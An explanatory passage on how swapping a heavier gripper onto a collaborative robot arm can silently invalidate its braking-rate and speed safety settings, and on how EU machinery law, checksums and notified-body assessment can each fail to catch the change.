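Suppose a factory fits a heavier gripper to a robot arm that works near people, and a software supplier retrains the learned controller to use it. The extra weight halves the arm's braking rate from 2.5 to 1.25 m/s². Under the distance formula for robots, the permitted speed at 2 m from a person then falls from 1.41 to 0.85 m/s. If nobody updates the setting and the person walks towards the arm, the arm will still be moving at about 0.7 m/s when it reaches them.

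The arm's maker measured the arm's stopping distances at several loads but does not know which gripper the factory has fitted. Under EU law, the integrator that built the cell counts as the manufacturer of the complete machine. It assessed the original gripper and entered a braking rate that was correct at the time. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard includes checksums, which are short codes calculated from the safety settings and used to verify them. A checksum would reveal an altered setting, but not that the unaltered braking rate became wrong when the factory changed the gripper.

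The factory is therefore best placed to notice the problem. The *Guide pratique sur la notion d'IA* (2025) from UNM, a French standards body for mechanical engineering, tells companies to revise the risk analysis if a change alters the operating conditions or creates new dangerous situations. A production manager who thinks of the gripper as an ordinary spare part may never check whether changing it has either effect.

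The factory also takes over the manufacturer's legal duties if it makes a "substantial modification" as the Machinery Regulation defines it. The original manufacturer must not have foreseen the change, and the change must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A gripper heavier than the integrator's instructions allow would meet the conditions on foresight and risk. But if a lower speed setting makes the cell safe again, the change arguably isn't substantial. The factory would still have its duties as an employer, but nobody would have to repeat the formal assessment of the machine.

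An assessor might not catch the error either. If the cell uses a conventional scanner, its manufacturer may never have needed a notified body. If it uses a learned detector, the notified body examined a version tested with the old gripper and will not know about the new one unless someone reports it. The software supplier may consider the retraining a performance update, and each party can still produce a document that was correct for the old gripper.

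In a process plant, a new feedstock can make the existing trip setting unsafe, as a larger feed pump can, even if nobody changes the equipment. If the new material makes the column's level rise much faster, the trip may act too late. In normal operation, the learned controller may adjust to the material so well that the level barely moves, so the operators have no reason to question the setting.
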